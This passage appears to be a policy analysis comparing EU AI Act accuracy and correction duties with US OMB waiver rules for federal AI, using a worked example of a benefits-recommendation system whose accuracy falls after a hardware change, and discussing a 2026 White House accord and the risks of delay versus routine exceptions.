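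Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system's instructions for use to state the computing power and hardware it needs and describe foreseeable circumstances that could change its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, because 95% might be excellent for one job and dangerous for another.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer meets the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organizations using the system. If the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the provider must also tell the national market surveillance authority. A provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is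 higher.

The closest thing to a waiver in the EU AI Act is Article 46. For exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life and health, a national authority can allow a system to be used for a limited period before its conformity assessment (the formal check against the Act) is complete. But the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, so it cannot use Article 46 to excuse a system that is not accurate enough.

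None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so moving an old system to different hardware could bring it under the Act.

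### From 95% to 91%

Suppose a system recommends whether to grant disability benefits, and staff usually follow it. On 2,000 past claims with known correct answers, it is right 95% of the time. The supplier then moves it to cheaper hardware that can only run a compressed version, and accuracy on the same number of claims falls to 91%. The drop is about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. In an office that handles 200,000 claims a year, wrong recommendations would rise from 10,000 to 18,000.

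The average can also hide a much larger loss for some claimants. If 80% of the claims are typed and accuracy on those is still 95%, accuracy on the handwritten ones must be

$\frac{0.91 - 0.80 \times 0.95}{0.20} = 75\%$

| | A US agency under M-25-21 | The EU from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Does 91% break the rules? | Not by itself, because the memorandum sets no accuracy level | Yes, while the instructions still declare 95%. It may do so even after a correction, if 91% is too low for deciding benefits |
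| What must be fixed? | The agency must reassess the system and update its tests and impact assessment | The supplier must restore 95%, or show that 91% is suitable and correct the instructions and technical file |
| Who can approve it? | The official who signs for the risk, or the Chief AI Officer if the agency wants to skip a practice | Nobody can approve a false declaration. The supplier usually judges first whether 91% is suitable, and the authorities can disagree |
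| Who must be told? | OMB and the public, but only about a waiver | The benefits office, and the market surveillance authority if claimants' rights are at risk |

In the US, the hardware change almost certainly counts as a "significant modification", which M-25-21 defines partly as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The agency can keep the 91% version without a waiver if it repeats the necessary work and an official accepts the risk. It would need a waiver if, say, the old servers were failing and it wanted to switch before the independent review was finished. A long halt in benefit decisions might well be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, but saving money would be much harder to justify under either ground for a waiver. Claimants could appeal a refusal of benefits, but nobody would have to tell them that the system had become less accurate.

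In the EU, responsibility depends on who changed the hardware. If the benefits office ran the system on weaker machines than the instructions specify, it would breach its own duty to follow them. If the change counted as a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance, the office would take on the provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment.

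The supplier could avoid most of this by testing both versions before the sale and declaring 95% on one kind of hardware and 91% on the other. It could also declare 90% from the start and never fall below it. The Act gives suppliers a reason to declare lower figures, but competition for buyers pushes them to declare the highest they can.

### The White House accord

Neither set of rules would normally cover a change like Anthropic's lower reasoning default in Claude Code. M-25-21 governs only what federal agencies use, and a general coding tool is not one of the EU's high-risk uses. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for all AI) is a set of voluntary commitments, signed on 29 September 2026, that applies to the developers themselves. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta,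 Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they do not settle whether a change made after release is covered. An auditor examining internal controls could ask who approved such a change and what the tests had shown. But having an auditor does not oblige a company to retest a model after changing its settings, or to tell customers. The January standards could require both. If they let each company decide which changes matter, they will have the same weakness as the companies' own safety policies, which the companies can rewrite.

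### Delay harms people too

The main argument for waivers is that switching off a useful system, or never introducing it, also hurts people. When OMB was drafting M-24-10, Stanford RegLab (2024), a university group, warned that broad requirements could delay improvements to systems that serve the Americans in greatest need. It wanted OMB to distinguish software that turns scanned documents into text from AI that makes decisions about people. The VA's high-impact systems include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. If one of these worked well but lacked a channel for public feedback, turning it off might harm patients more than the missing channel would.

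There is good evidence that the government is slow to adopt AI. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has said that buying and security checks often take so long that agencies get only outdated technology. Brookings found that a risk-averse culture was holding back adoption, and that nearly 60% of AI uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet deployed. But neither Ueland nor Brookings counted people harmed by the wait, and Brookings also blames shortages of money and skilled staff, which waivers would not fix. One possible example of harm is Homeland Security's retirement in 2026 of a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. FedScoop did not report why it was retired, and the tool may not have worked.

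### When exceptions become routine

Before M-24-10 was final, critics saw the opposite danger. The non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) asked OMB to clarify when agencies could grant waivers and to make the waivers more transparent. Upturn, another advocacy group, wanted agencies to be allowed to skip discrimination tests only if a specific legal barrier kept them from collecting the necessary data and no other testing method would work.

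The 206 extensions are the best evidence for the critics, because a deadline has little force when nine in ten systems do not have to meet it. In OMB's defence, the rules were then less than nine months old, and it reviewed how agencies would limit the risk while they caught up. The newness of the rules was a weaker excuse by April 2026. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at CDT, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024 and called it "pretty concerning" that some were still struggling.

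Formal waivers have not become routine. The pressure to relax requirements seems instead to affect decisions about which systems need safeguards at all. VA OIG (2026) found that the VA had not identified its chatbots, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, as uses that required the minimum practices. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. One VA AI leader told investigators that staff had read OMB's guidance as an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". According to U.S. Medicine, the inspector general had been worried enough to send VA physicians an advisory in February, before finishing the report.

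A recorded waiver is better than an unexplained downgrade because it shows which safeguard is missing and who decided to do without it, and someone must review it within a year. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish their reasons for waivers and downgrades, but OMB's reporting instructions set a deadline only for waiver summaries.

Bringing back extensions might also help. An agency that needs three more months for an independent review must now switch off a useful system, claim that the review would impede critical operations, or find a reason why the system is not high-impact. A public extension with a fixed end date would let the agency describe its situation more honestly, provided that OMB did not grant extensions to nearly everyone again.
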